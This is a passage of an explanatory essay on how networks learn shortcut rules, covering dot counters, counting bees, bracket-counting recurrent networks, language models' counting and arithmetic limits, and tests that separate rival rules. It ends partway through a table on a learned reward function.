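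The shortcut probably scored higher than the intended rule. A network that learns by tasting has to try unfamiliar items, so it will sometimes eat poison, while a network that alternates makes at most one mistake before it finds its place in the sequence. Selection therefore probably favored the wrong rule, whereas in the dot example it favors neither A nor D.

The published design solved the problem by presenting each day's four items in random order. Some regularity remains because each day has two foods and two poisons, so the next item on the same day is of the opposite kind two times out of three. Between the last item of one day and the first of the next, the chance is one half. A network that knew the kind of the last item and always expected the opposite would be right 62.5% of the time. This does no harm here, because a network that remembers the items can do far better.

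### Number against size

The number of items in a picture is harder to separate from their size than from their order. Suppose a picture has n equal circles with a fixed total area A. Each has radius √(A/(πn)), so their total edge length is 2√(πAn), which grows with the square root of n. If the total edge length is fixed at C instead, each radius is C/(2πn) and the total area is C²/(4πn), which shrinks as n grows. Fixing either quantity therefore leaves the other as a cue to n. *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines* (2019) adds the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the items, and notes that full experimental control over such features is impossible.

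The closest neuroevolution experiment has this confound in every case. *From Size Perception to Counting* (Barabash Katz, Benbassat and colleagues, 2013) tested whether counting could have evolved from a sense of size. It used NEAT, a method that starts with small networks and adds neurons and connections over the generations. The input was a two-by-four grid of cells, each on or off, which allows 256 patterns. Each network had eight outputs, also on or off. In the size task, the network had to turn on at least four outputs if at least four input cells were on, and fewer than four otherwise. In the counting task, it had to turn on exactly as many outputs as there were input cells on, in any positions.

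In each of 90 runs per version, a population of 100 networks evolved to count. Some populations evolved on counting alone. Others first spent 25 generations on the size task, and a control group first spent 25 generations sorting patterns that the researchers had labelled "big" or "small" at random. Networks that started with size got better counting scores on new patterns than those trained only on counting, but so did networks that started with the random labels. This improvement therefore doesn't show that counting builds on size in particular.

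The experiment also could not separate counting from measuring area, because the number of lit cells is the total lit area. D's rule would get a perfect score on all 256 patterns, and so would a network that copied each input cell to the matching output without adding anything up. Barabash Katz and colleagues introduce counting as judging how many blobs are present, but four lit cells in a row make one blob, and the correct output was four. If they had scored the number of blobs, their 109 connected patterns would have separated counting from measuring area, because a connected pattern is a single blob however many cells are lit.

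The researchers tested networks on a different type of pattern from the one used in training. Networks trained on connected patterns and tested on disconnected ones did better than those trained and tested the other way round, with best scores of 98.1 and 57.4 out of 100 respectively. The network that scored 98.1 had lost one of its eight inputs to a mutation, so it could not distinguish two patterns that differed only in the corresponding cell, although their counts differ by one. A near-perfect score therefore did not require an exact count.

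### Bees, and networks that model them

Biologists face the same difficulty with animals, and their experiments show how to test rival cues against each other. MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021), in *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, trained 20 honeybees on cards with one to four black shapes. Ten bees found sugar solution at the cards with more shapes and bitter quinine at the others, and ten learned the reverse. All the cards had the same total black area, but number was still closely correlated with edge length (rank correlation 0.93) and with spatial frequency (0.92), which reflects how often an image alternates between dark and light.

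On cards with an unfamiliar shape, the bees followed the number rule in 71% of their choices. The researchers then offered three-shape cards alongside two-shape cards, and gave the two-shape cards more edge, a larger hull and a higher spatial frequency. Only 37% of choices followed number. When all the cards had two shapes, about two thirds of choices still went to the cards with more edge, a larger hull and a higher spatial frequency. Keeping area equal had ruled out one rival to the number rule but left at least these three.

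MaBouDi and colleagues also built a network of nine simulated neurons. Seven respond to spatial frequency, one produces the choice, and one signals reward or punishment. The network gets information about number only through spatial frequency, yet it transferred the "more" or "less" rule to new shapes, to numbers outside its training range and to blank cards. An earlier study had taken the same behaviour in bees as evidence that they understand number and even zero. But a blank card also has no edges and no spatial frequency, so it comes lowest on all three scales and can't distinguish a rule based on number from one based on edges or spatial frequency.

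In *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons* (2018), Vasas and Chittka hand-built a four-neuron model that uses a different shortcut. They assume that a bee flies closely over each item once. One unit responds to changes in brightness, and another adds them up. Since the bee meets one change on entering an item and another on leaving it, the total for n items is roughly proportional to 2n, and the threshold for landing allows for this. The model matches bees' choices well, and it also picks a blank card over one with two items, which real bees failed to do. But a ring with a light centre would produce four changes if the bee crossed the middle, so the model would count it as two items.

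None of this proves that bees can't count. *Counting insects* describes experiments that put flight distance in conflict with the number of landmarks passed. Most bees searched at the familiar distance, but a clear minority searched at the familiar landmark number. A later laboratory experiment found that bees can learn number itself, up to about four. *An insect brain organizes numbers on a left-to-right mental number line* also maintains that bees definitely extract number from what they see. A bee may use whichever cue its training made most reliable, so a result on one set of cards may not hold for another.

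*Evolution of Embodied Agents on a Numerical Cognition Task* (Izquierdo, 2024) also tests landmark counting, using evolved networks. An agent moves along a line past three, four or five identical landmarks and finds food at one of them. The program then removes the food and returns the agent to the start, and the agent has to find the same landmark again. To stop agents relying on distance, Izquierdo varied both the initial distance and the spacing between landmarks, using 13, 15 or 17 units for each. Of 1,200 evolutionary runs, 32 produced a successful agent, 22 of them with three landmarks.

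This variation may have been too small to rule out that the agents relied on distance. If the first landmark was 13 to 17 units away, the second was at 26 to 34 and the third at 39 to 51. These ranges don't overlap, so an agent could have found the right one of three landmarks by roughly remembering how far away the food was. The first overlap is between the fourth landmark, at 52 to 68 units, and the fifth, at 65 to 85. Izquierdo later tested the three-landmark agents with initial distances and spacings from 0 to 40. They succeeded over a range of placements 5.9 to 36.9 times as large as in training, and rough distance seems unlikely to explain the results of the agents with the highest ratios.

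Izquierdo names another rival that the experiment did not rule out. Every landmark was two units wide, so an agent could have added up its sensor's activity over time instead of counting landmarks. The total width passed is always twice the number of landmarks, so this is D's confound again, with a scale of two. Landmarks of different widths would separate the two rules.

### Do image networks contain number detectors?

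Nasr and colleagues looked for units that detect number in a network trained by gradient descent to recognise objects in photographs, not to count. They showed it three sets of dot pictures, using 16 different numbers of items from 1 to 30. One set had dots of random size and spacing, one held total area and density constant, and one used varied shapes with a constant convex hull. They classified a unit as a number detector if its response differed significantly between numbers but not between sets. By this criterion, 3,601 of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer (9.6%) were number detectors.

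Zhang and Wu (2020) argue in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* that this was an artefact of using only 336 pictures, seven for each combination of number and set. Half of the criterion is that there be no significant difference, and a small sample can easily miss a difference that exists. With 20 pictures per combination, the share of detectors fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero. With the original seven, an untrained network with random weights had 12.8%.

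Others interpret the detectors in untrained networks differently. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, present them as a possible origin of the number sense in newborn animals. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* treats them as the product of mechanisms built into the network's structure. Zhang and Wu's result undermines the claim that these units respond only to number. The units may still carry information about number, since with enough pictures even a slight sensitivity to dot size disqualifies a unit.

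Zhang and Wu also trained the same type of network to count, using 9,600 pictures from all three sets. It was right on 95.6% of new pictures of the same kinds. When they increased the variation in object size by 50%, accuracy fell to 64.2%, though it stayed high for one, two and four objects. The training pictures included a set with constant total area, so D's rule would not have fit all of them. But what the network learned still depended on the range of object sizes in training.

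### Recent tests with area or spacing held constant

Wang and Varma (2025), in *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts*, followed an image classifier through 90 rounds of training on photographs. After each round they showed it pictures of one to nine items and compared its internal responses. People tell two numbers apart more easily when the ratio between them is larger, and the network's responses came to follow a similar pattern. The pattern was strong in four of the six picture sets, including circles with equal total area and circles with equal total circumference.

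Passing those two tests separately is weak evidence of a sense of number. By the formulas above, circumference still grows with number in the first set, and area still shrinks with number in the second. A network that responded to both circumference and area could therefore produce an orderly pattern in each set. The pattern was weakest in the two most varied sets, one of mixed shapes in different sizes and the other of clip art from the web. That would fit a network that relied on simpler visual cues, but the extra variety could also have made any sense of number harder to detect.

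Models that answer in words give more direct evidence. *Visual enumeration remains challenging for multimodal generative AI* (Testolin, Hou and Zorzi, 2025) tested such models on up to ten items of varying size. None of them, including GPT-4V and Gemini Pro, which have since been superseded, could reliably name the number of items, and the errors often depended on the type of object. Random sizes make total area a less precise cue, but more items still cover more area on average.

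*NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) controls area more strictly in 10,800 pictures of 1 to 100 objects. In the baseline pictures, every object has the same size, so total area is proportional to number. A second condition fixes total area at the baseline value for 100 objects, and a third fixes the perimeter of the hull around the objects. The paper tests seven open models on these pictures, with twelve possible answers to choose from.

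| Average accuracy | Baseline | Total area fixed | Hull perimeter fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four stronger models | 77.8% | 79.1% | 77.7% |
| Three weaker models | 20.2% | 32.2% | 20.9% |

A model that used D's rule, with one baseline object as the unit, would answer 100 for every picture in the second condition and be right a twelfth of the time. The stronger models clearly don't do this. But fixing total area didn't remove every cue. Each object had to shrink as the number grew, so a model could work out the number from the size of any one object. Fixing the area also made the objects larger than in the baseline for every number below 100. Larger objects may be easier to see, which could explain why accuracy rose.

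### The agent that followed the expert

The expert's behaviour was the confound for the agent that followed an expert from one coloured sphere to the next. The correct order was random in each episode. In training, the expert could disappear partway through, so the agent also learned to remember the route. An extra training signal taught the agent to predict the expert's position, but the agent was never rewarded for following the expert.

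Shah and colleagues substituted an anti-expert that visited the spheres in the worst possible order and never left. The agent followed it and scored far worse than one that moved at random. Its inputs included the rewards it had just received, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. The upside-down view had left it unable to do the task, whereas with the anti-expert it still moved skilfully around obstacles.

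During the agent's training, the expert's route matched the correct order, just as the total area of the dots matched their number in D's training pictures. The reward was right in both cases, and two rules that earned it gave different results only when someone changed a feature that training had held fixed. Halving D's output restores the right answer when all the dots have area 2, but no fixed correction to the agent's route would help with the anti-expert, because the right order changes from episode to episode. The agent's developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners, including some it should not follow.

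### Finding inputs on which the rivals disagree

One picture of three dots of area 2 is enough to detect D, which reports 6. A network that passes this test might still have learned another wrong rule, such as reporting total edge length. If we measure area and edge length in units of one training dot, a dot of area a has an edge length of √a. Each training dot then has an area and edge length of 1, so the training pictures can't separate these rules either.

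A less obvious rival rule squares the total edge length and divides by the total area. For n dots that all have area a, the total edge length is n√a and the total area is na, so the result is n²a/(na) = n. A network that computed this ratio would give the right number for dots of any size, as long as all the dots in a picture were the same size. Only pictures with mixed dot sizes can distinguish this rule from counting.

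| Picture | Number | Total area | Total edge | Edge² ÷ area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three dots of area 1 (training) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Three dots of area 2 | 3 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |
| Four dots of area ¼ | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Four dots of area 1 and one of area 16 | 5 | 20 | 8 | 3.2 |

The last picture separates all four rules at once. The same approach works for other tasks. The designer can list the simple rules that would do well on the training cases, calculate what each would output on possible new inputs, and choose inputs on which the outputs differ by more than the error allowed in training.

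To find rival rules, designers can measure how closely each input feature correlates with the right answer, as MaBouDi and colleagues did for edge length and spatial frequency. They should also check what the training program never varies, such as the order of cases, the width of landmarks or the honesty of a partner. They can also train a network without the information that the intended rule needs. If Ellefsen and colleagues had disconnected the eight inputs that identify the items, the network could still have scored well by using the alternating sequence, which would have revealed a shortcut. The nine-neuron bee model similarly shows that spatial frequency alone is enough to pass.

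MaBouDi and colleagues warn against testing the rivals one at a time, because an animal may learn several redundant cues and use whichever are available, so removing one has little effect. They recommend varying all the cues in training and then testing them together. In an earlier experiment, some of the same researchers showed bumblebees ten cards at once, including pairs with the same number of shapes but different edge lengths, areas or hulls. The bees didn't favour either card in these pairs, which suggests they weren't using those cues. They could still have been responding to how long each card took to scan.

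One separating case is enough to expose a wrong rule in a test, but a training set needs enough of them to affect the score. If a run accepts any network with a mean squared error below 0.2, it rejects D only when at least 1.8% of the training pictures have dots of area 2. With dots of area 4, D's errors are three times as large and its squared errors nine times as large, so about one picture in 500 is enough. The more strongly the rules disagree on the separating cases, the fewer of those cases the training set needs.

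The list of rivals will always be incomplete, because every training set has constant features that nobody thinks to vary. Shah and colleagues discuss keeping many functions that fit the training data and asking a person to decide wherever the functions disagree. Designers could also use these disagreements to choose new training cases without thinking of the rivals themselves. But if all the functions report total area, they will all output six for three dots of area 2, and this method won't flag the case.

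## Testing the network beyond the cases that earned its score

Designers can also test a trained network without having a particular rival rule in mind. They can fit a straight line to its outputs, multiply its inputs by a constant, or give it larger inputs than any in training. These tests need only inputs and outputs, so they work the same way whether the network was trained by evolution, reinforcement learning or gradient descent.

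### Fitting a line to the outputs

Suppose a dot counter outputs 3.1, 4.9, 7.0, 9.1 and 10.9 for pictures of one to five dots. The outputs have mean 7 and the right answers have mean 3. The products of their paired differences from the mean sum to 19.8, and the squared differences of the right answers sum to 10. The line that fits the outputs with the least squared error therefore has

slope = 19.8/10 = 1.98 and intercept = 7 − 1.98 × 3 = 1.06.

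The counter's outputs have a correlation above 0.999 with the right answers, but they are roughly 2n + 1 rather than n. All five are within 0.12 of the fitted line. If these deviations are independent and normally distributed, the 95% confidence intervals are about 1.87 to 2.09 for the slope and 0.69 to 1.43 for the intercept, so a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 are both very unlikely.

Least squares fits a line to any list of outputs, even if the rule that produced them isn't a straight line. For a network that squares the number of dots, the fitted line has a slope of 6 and an intercept of −7. The errors around that line are 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2, and their U shape is a sign that the rule is curved. Network D, which reports total dot area, has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 on its training pictures, as a perfect counter would. On the mixed set, where half the pictures have dots of area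 2, its slope is 1.5, although it doesn't output 1.5n for any picture. Fitting a separate line for each dot size gives the true slopes of 1 and 2.

A slope below 1 isn't always a scaling error either. As with the counselling ratings, correctly scaled outputs can vary less than the right answers. Their slope then equals the square of their correlation with the right answers, so a correlation of 0.8 gives a slope of 0.64.

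A fitted line can also look nearly perfect when many of the answers are wrong. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small language models 16,991 multiplication problems with numbers of one to four digits. Qwen3.5-2B got only 56.4% right, but its wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1%, so a line fitted to its answers would have a slope very close to 1. That slope would not show a pattern in the model's errors. When the model got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% for guesses. Two related models showed a weaker version of this pattern, and the Llama and Gemma models did not show it.

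### Multiplying the input

To use this test, the designer works out what the intended rule requires when every input is multiplied by k. If the rule is to add two numbers, doubling both should double the answer. A network that computes x + y + 1 outputs 8 for 3 and 4 but 15 rather than 16 for 6 and 8, so it fails. A network that computes 2(x + y) goes from 14 to 28 and passes, so the test can detect an offset but not a scale.

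When a network counts dots from the brightness of each pixel, doubling the input makes the dots brighter without changing their number. The output should stay the same, but in many networks it rises because of how their units work. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, adds a constant called the bias to the weighted sum of its inputs. It outputs the total z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

Take a network of such units with no biases, whose output is a weighted sum of the last layer. If k is positive, max(0, kz) = k·max(0, z). Multiplying the input by k multiplies every total in the first layer by k, and therefore every output of that layer. Those outputs are the inputs to the second layer, so the same thing happens there and in every later layer, which gives

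f(kx) = k·f(x).

A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(kx) = kf(x) for any positive k. Counting requires f(kx) = f(x), because making dots brighter doesn't change how many there are. When k isn't 1, both equations can hold only if f(x) is zero, so the network can't count the same dots correctly at two different brightnesses. If it correctly reports n for n dots of brightness 1, it reports 2n for the same dots at brightness 2.

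With biases, the relation is less simple. If we write f(x; b) for the output of a network with biases b, multiplying both the input and all the biases by k multiplies every layer by k, as before. It follows that

f(kx; b) = k·f(x; b/k).

As k grows, b/k shrinks towards zero, so for large inputs the network behaves more and more like one without biases. Its output then grows in proportion to the input, whatever the intended rule is.

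The formula doesn't give the input size at which this happens. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that it happens almost immediately outside the training range. They trained ReLU networks by gradient descent on various functions, then followed the predictions out of the training range along straight lines from the origin. A linear fit to these predictions always had a squared correlation above 0.99. They also proved that the slope along each line approaches a constant for idealised two-layer networks, with infinitely many units and infinitely small training steps. The remaining difference shrinks in proportion to one over the distance from the origin.

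A network of this kind can therefore learn a curve well and still go wrong just outside the training range. Suppose it matches x² perfectly from 0 to 5 and then continues in a straight line with the curve's slope at 5, which is 10. For an input of 10, it outputs 25 + 50 = 75 instead of 100.

Networks extrapolate linear rules better, but only if the training inputs are varied enough. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised network learns a linear rule everywhere if it has enough training inputs and they lie in every direction from the origin. In experiments, errors were much larger when one input variable stayed constant or when some had only one sign. Pixel brightness is never negative, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a dot counter unless the program first shifts the brightness values to include negative ones.

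Other kinds of unit extrapolate differently. Networks of tanh units, which level off at −1 and 1, extrapolated well only when the target was also a tanh function. For a quadratic target, a two-layer network of squaring units extrapolated well but a four-layer one didn't, because each extra layer squares the result again.

A network without biases passes a proportionality test even if its weights are random, so passing gives no information about its training. For other networks, a pass is evidence only about the inputs scaled in the test. Two pictures with different arrangements of dots lie in different directions in input space, so the output can be right when one is scaled and wrong when the other is.

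### A counter that leaks

Language models and many other networks can't be tested this way, because their inputs are symbols, and a symbol such as the letter "a" can't be multiplied by two. But the designer can test them on longer inputs.

Recurrent networks process a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a set of numbers called the state. The simplest counter of this kind adds 1 to its state at every step. If it first multiplies the old state by u, then

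c_t = u·c_(t−1) + 1.

Starting from zero, this gives c_t = 1 + u + u² + … + u^(t−1), which equals (1 − uᵗ)/(1 − u) if u is not 1. With u = 0.99, the counter loses 1% of its count at every step:

| Steps | Count | Rounded |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.56 | 10 |
| 11 | 10.47 | 10 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 99.996 | 100 |

With its outputs rounded, this counter is correct up to 10 and makes its first mistake at 11. Its output never exceeds 100, however long the sequence is. A line fitted to its unrounded outputs for 1 to 10 steps has a slope of 0.95 and an intercept of 0.11, which looks like a small scaling error. But the line predicts an output of 95 after 100 steps, about 32 higher than the counter's actual output. The slope test can be badly wrong outside the range on which the designer ran it.

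### Recurrent networks that count brackets

Trained recurrent counters fail in much the same way. In *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023) studied the smallest possible case, a network whose state is a single number *h*. At each step, the network multiplies *h* by a weight *U*, then adds *a* for an opening bracket or *b* for a closing one. It counts exactly if *h* ends at zero for every sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, in any order, and for no other sequence.

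They proved that this requires U = 1 and b = −a, with a not zero. The sequence "()" must end at zero, so b + Ua = 0. So must "(())" and "()()", which give

b + Ub + U²a + U³a = 0 and b + Ua + U²b + U³a = 0.

Subtracting one equation from the other and dividing by U leaves b + Ua = a + Ub, or b − a = U(b − a). So either U = 1, which gives b = −a, or a = b. If a = b, then b + Ua = 0 gives U = −1, but then "((" also ends at zero, which is wrong. Conversely, if U = 1 and b = −a, the state after n opening and m closing brackets is (n − m)a, for sequences of any length.

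The value of a is free, so a network that counts brackets in twos is as exact as one that counts in ones. The weight U has no such freedom, and if it is 0.99 the network leaks. The researchers trained these networks by gradient descent to decide whether there were more opening brackets than closing ones, or to choose between more, equal and fewer. Each setting had ten runs. The table gives the average accuracy of the networks without biases:

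| Task | Training length | In training | 20 brackets | 50 brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers | 2 | 100% | 69.2% | 69.0% |
| Two answers | 4 | 100% | 94.8% | 89.3% |
| Two answers | 8 | 100% | 96.9% | 92.7% |
| Three answers | 4 | 100% | 79.5% | 67.2% |
| Three answers | 8 | 100% | 94.4% | 85.7% |

Every row has a perfect training score. The trained weights came closer to meeting the two conditions as the training sequences got longer, but generally didn't meet them. Weights that meet them exactly exist, and a person can write them by hand or find them with a training score that favours networks with short descriptions.

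Training on longer sequences postpones the failure. In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) trained three kinds of recurrent network on sequences of 2 to 50 properly nested brackets. One kind was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which has adjustable gates that control how much of its state it keeps. All ten LSTMs got at least 99.8% of sequences right at lengths of 52 to 100. At a length of 1,000, none of them got any sequence entirely right, and their first mistake came after about 917 brackets on average.

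ReLU networks did worse on average, with 74.2% on the sequences of 52 to 100, but the only network to get any of the longest sequences right was a ReLU network, which got 4% of them. A ReLU network can count exactly with ordinary weights, whereas an LSTM needs its gates fully open or shut, and training rarely pushes them that far. Among the LSTMs, a lower error on held-out short sequences went with a later first mistake and explained about half of the variation in when that mistake occurred, compared with only 9% among the ReLU networks.

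The order of the brackets matters too. Suppose the leaky counter above subtracts 1 for each closing bracket. After ten opening brackets followed by ten closing ones, it reads −0.91 instead of 0. After ten copies of "()", which have as many brackets, it reads −0.09. The leak removes a fraction of the current count, so it removes more when the count is high. El-Naggar and colleagues observed this in their LSTMs, which did better on sequences where the count often returned to zero. With 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, most of the LSTMs failed shortly before the end, because their counts had already fallen too low. So a range test needs high counts as well as long sequences, and a tester who only strings together short examples will miss the leak.

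### From a leak to an offset of one

One of these experiments produced an offset. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, trained an LSTM by gradient descent to accept a string of n letters "a" only if exactly n letters "b" followed. It trained on n up to 100 and was correct up to n = 256. Beyond that, it rejected the correct strings and accepted those with one extra "b", and the error grew as n increased further. A second LSTM was trained on n up to 50 to check for equal numbers of three letters. From about n = 100, it accepted strings with one extra "b" as well as the correct ones, and above n = 120 it accepted only those with the extra "b".

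Weiss and colleagues explain that the gates weren't quite fully open, so the network might add 0.99 for each "a" and subtract 0.98 for each "b". After 98 of each letter, the count would be 98 × 0.01 = 0.98, and one more "b" would bring it to exactly zero. The network would have learned a ratio of 0.99 to 0.98, which rounds to equality for short strings and requires an extra "b" for every 98 "a"s. At 98 "a"s, this would look like the rule "one more b than a". A designer who measured the offset at one length and subtracted it would be wrong at other lengths.

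The researchers also tested the first LSTM on 1,000 random strings with n up to about 200, twice the training range, and it got all of them right. Its failures begin just above that range. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) trained on the same task was already accepting strings with an extra "b" at n = 39, well inside its training range, but it still got 87% of the random strings right.

### Agents that count by acting

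The networks above learned from labelled examples. *Modelling the development of counting with memory-augmented neural networks* (Dulberg, Webb and Cohen, 2021) used reinforcement learning instead. Its agents saw a row of 40 places, some of which held objects, and had to hand over N objects one at a time, then signal that they were done. The right number earned a reward of 5. A wrong number earned −1 for each object too many or too few, so this reward did penalise an agent that always gave one extra.

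Training used N from 1 to 10 and testing used 11 to 15, with 30 agents of each design. Agents built on a plain LSTM or on a transformer, the design behind most language models, did well up to about 5, got worse from there, and failed completely from 11 to 15. Only 3 of the 30 transformers reached 66% accuracy on every number in the training range, so the transformers' failure above 10 is weak evidence of a problem specific to larger numbers. Two other designs compared the current count with the requested number, one through an external memory and one directly, and both succeeded well beyond 10.

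A separate module, which had learned the sequence from 1 to 15 before the task began, gave all the agents the current count at every step. The successful agents had therefore learned to stop when the count matched the request. They hadn't learned to count without limit, and they couldn't be tested beyond 15 because the module had no higher numbers.

A network's design can make this test impossible. In *Emerging Representations for Counting in a Neural Network Agent*, Sabathiel, McClelland and Solstad trained an agent to imitate a teacher on four counting tasks. It performed perfectly on the numbers one to nine, but its output had no words for larger numbers, so no input could show whether it had learned to count or had learned nine separate cases.

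Some evolved networks learn a still narrower kind of counting. In *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*, Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin evolved agents that forage on a grid and must stand still on a food item for exactly K steps to eat it. Fitness was proportional to the food eaten minus the poison eaten, and K stayed the same throughout a run. The agents couldn't be told to wait for a different time, so the rule they learned covered only one waiting time.

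Some of these agents used leaky neurons, which keep a fraction of their voltage from one step to the next and fire when it passes a threshold. In an agent that waited seven steps, the key neuron kept only 43%. It built up voltage over several steps, fired on the sixth, and triggered the eating movement on the seventh. With a constant input of 1, such a neuron's voltage would be 1, 1.43, 1.61, 1.69 and 1.73 after one to five steps, so it barely changes between the later steps. That is enough to time one fixed delay, but it is a poor basis for counting in general.

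To get longer waits, the researchers copied an agent that already waited K steps and evolved the copies in a new run to wait K + 1. They reached 35 this way before choosing to stop. Agents without leaky neurons reached 15. Each extra step took further evolution, so the 35-step agent is evidence about what evolution can build, not evidence that the 34-step agent has learned a rule that extends to 35.

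### Language models and longer lists

Recent language models pass short counting tests easily but often fail on longer lists. *The Position Curse* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion or more weights counted items almost perfectly in lists of up to 20. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical items without tools such as a calculator or code. For each model, they estimated the longest list it could count exactly more than half the time. The median was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 counted correctly up to 317, apart from a few isolated errors. Letting models reason before answering did not change the median.

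Most of the failures were sudden, unlike the slow drift of a leaky counter, and some were constant offsets. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave 47 wrong answers beyond its limit, and 32 of them were exactly 100 too low. It made the same mistake when it had to write the number in words, so the error doesn't seem to come from writing out the digits. A regression on those 32 answers alone would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of −100. But adding 100 to every answer would make the correct ones wrong, including nearly all the answers below the limit.

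The limit also depended on features that should be irrelevant to counting. One model counted copies of the letter "a" up to 89 when they were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs (§). Testing the range with one symbol therefore can't establish the range for another.

Errors can also come and go as length increases. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven older open models to count lists of 3 to 15 words. Several of them tended to give an even number when the right answer was odd. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-32B was right on every list of 10 items but on only 5% of the lists of 11. It would have seemed much more accurate in a test on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items than in a test on lists of 11, 13 and 15. Llama models usually answered too low, so the same test can reveal different rules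 in different models.

### Language models and longer numbers

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) had leading models of 2025 add pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits, with 100 problems at each length. Here too, every model that worked without running code became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, and most of its remaining errors came from not using the code or from miscopying the result.

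In many of the wrong sums, the model had misaligned the digits, which multiplies one of the two numbers by a power of ten. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted a number by three places, and the Gemini models by one. The likely cause is how each model splits up its input. GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three, and was noticeably more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

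The other common error was a wrong carry where a column added up to 9 or 10. These errors looked random and independent. If each such column goes wrong with probability p, a sum with n of them is correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. *AI-rithmetic* found that this formula fits most of the data. With p at 1%, the chance of a correct sum is 90% for ten such columns and 37% for a hundred. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same formula for long tasks in general, but finds that models' accuracy doesn't stay constant from step to step.

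A network that fails a range test may still have learned a procedure close to addition. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that addition has no exceptions, so any accuracy below 100% proves that a model never learned the rule and relies on a statistical pattern instead. If the learned rule is whatever function the network computes, an error does prove that the rule isn't addition, but it doesn't prove that the network relies on a statistical pattern. A procedure that carries correctly 99% of the time will fail on most hundred-column problems of this kind, yet it is much closer to addition than a table of remembered sums is. Repeating the test can help distinguish random slips, which scatter over different columns, from a leak or a misalignment, which pushes the answers the same way each time.

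Fine-tuning on more examples doesn't necessarily extend the range over which a network is accurate. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), a fine-tuned model still lost accuracy on longer sums. Weights that an AI agent wrote directly were exact up to 30 digits, even though the agent could run the model only up to 12 digits.

### How large a range a test can cover

Any accuracy figure depends on the range of problems the tester chose. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) proposes reporting the zero-error horizon, the largest problem size at which a model solves every problem. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 72 billion weights, look about equally good at multiplying numbers up to 20, but their horizons are 22 and 42, respectively.

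GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, had a horizon of 126 for multiplication. It first failed on 127 × 82, answering 10,314, which is 100 too low. It could tell whether a string of zeros and ones had an odd or even number of ones only up to a length of 4, and it got 11000 wrong.

One chance error on a small problem can lower the horizon a lot, and the result holds only for the wording the tester used. A small Qwen model had a horizon of 15 with one wording and 12 with another. Measuring the horizon also requires testing every case. This is manageable for the 15,876 products of numbers up to 126, but there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers to add, which is too many to test, and a sample can easily miss a rare error. For the one-number bracket counter, checking that U = 1 and b = −a shows that it is correct at every length, but this requires looking at the weights.

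## Reading the learned rule from inside the network

Reading the weights of a very simple dot counter can show what it will do on new pictures without testing it on them, as it did for the bracket counter on new sequences. Suppose a network multiplies the darkness of each pixel (1 for black, 0 for white) by 0.04, adds up the results and then adds 1. If each black training dot covers 50 pixels, it adds 2 to the output, so the network outputs 2n + 1 for n dots. The weights also show that the network measures area, so it would output 4n + 1 for dots with twice the area.

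Researchers have proved some small evolved counters correct from their weights, but most networks have far too many weights for this. The alternative is to look for a simpler description of what the network computes and use it to predict outputs for new inputs. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) described how a small transformer added numbers and used that description to predict that the network would do badly on a rare kind of sum, which experiments confirmed.

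*Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) gives 77,778 + 22,222 as an example. The units add to 10 and the other four columns each add to 9, so a carry runs all the way to the left and the answer is 100,000. If all digits are equally likely, about one in 22,000 pairs of five-digit numbers produces a carry like this. A test on 1,000 random sums would have about a 4% chance of including such a pair.

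### A learned reward that responded to missing goals

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found a wrong rule inside a network that computes rewards. An agent had to move through a small grid to a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 when the agent reached and covered the goal, and 0 otherwise. The researchers recorded an expert agent and trained the network by regression, fitting its outputs to the true rewards. Its inputs were two greyscale images of 11 by 11 pixels, one from before each step and one from after it.

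The network's outputs closely matched the true reward. The researchers made saliency maps, which show how much a slight change in each pixel would change the output. The output depended mainly on the second image. This was odd, because the environment's program uses the first image to find the goal and the second to check whether the agent is covering it.

An agent that covers the goal also hides it. Michaud and colleagues therefore conjectured that the network outputs 0 if a goal is visible anywhere in the second image, and 1 otherwise. They tested this with transitions that they made by hand:

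| Hand-made transition | True reward | Conjectured rule | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
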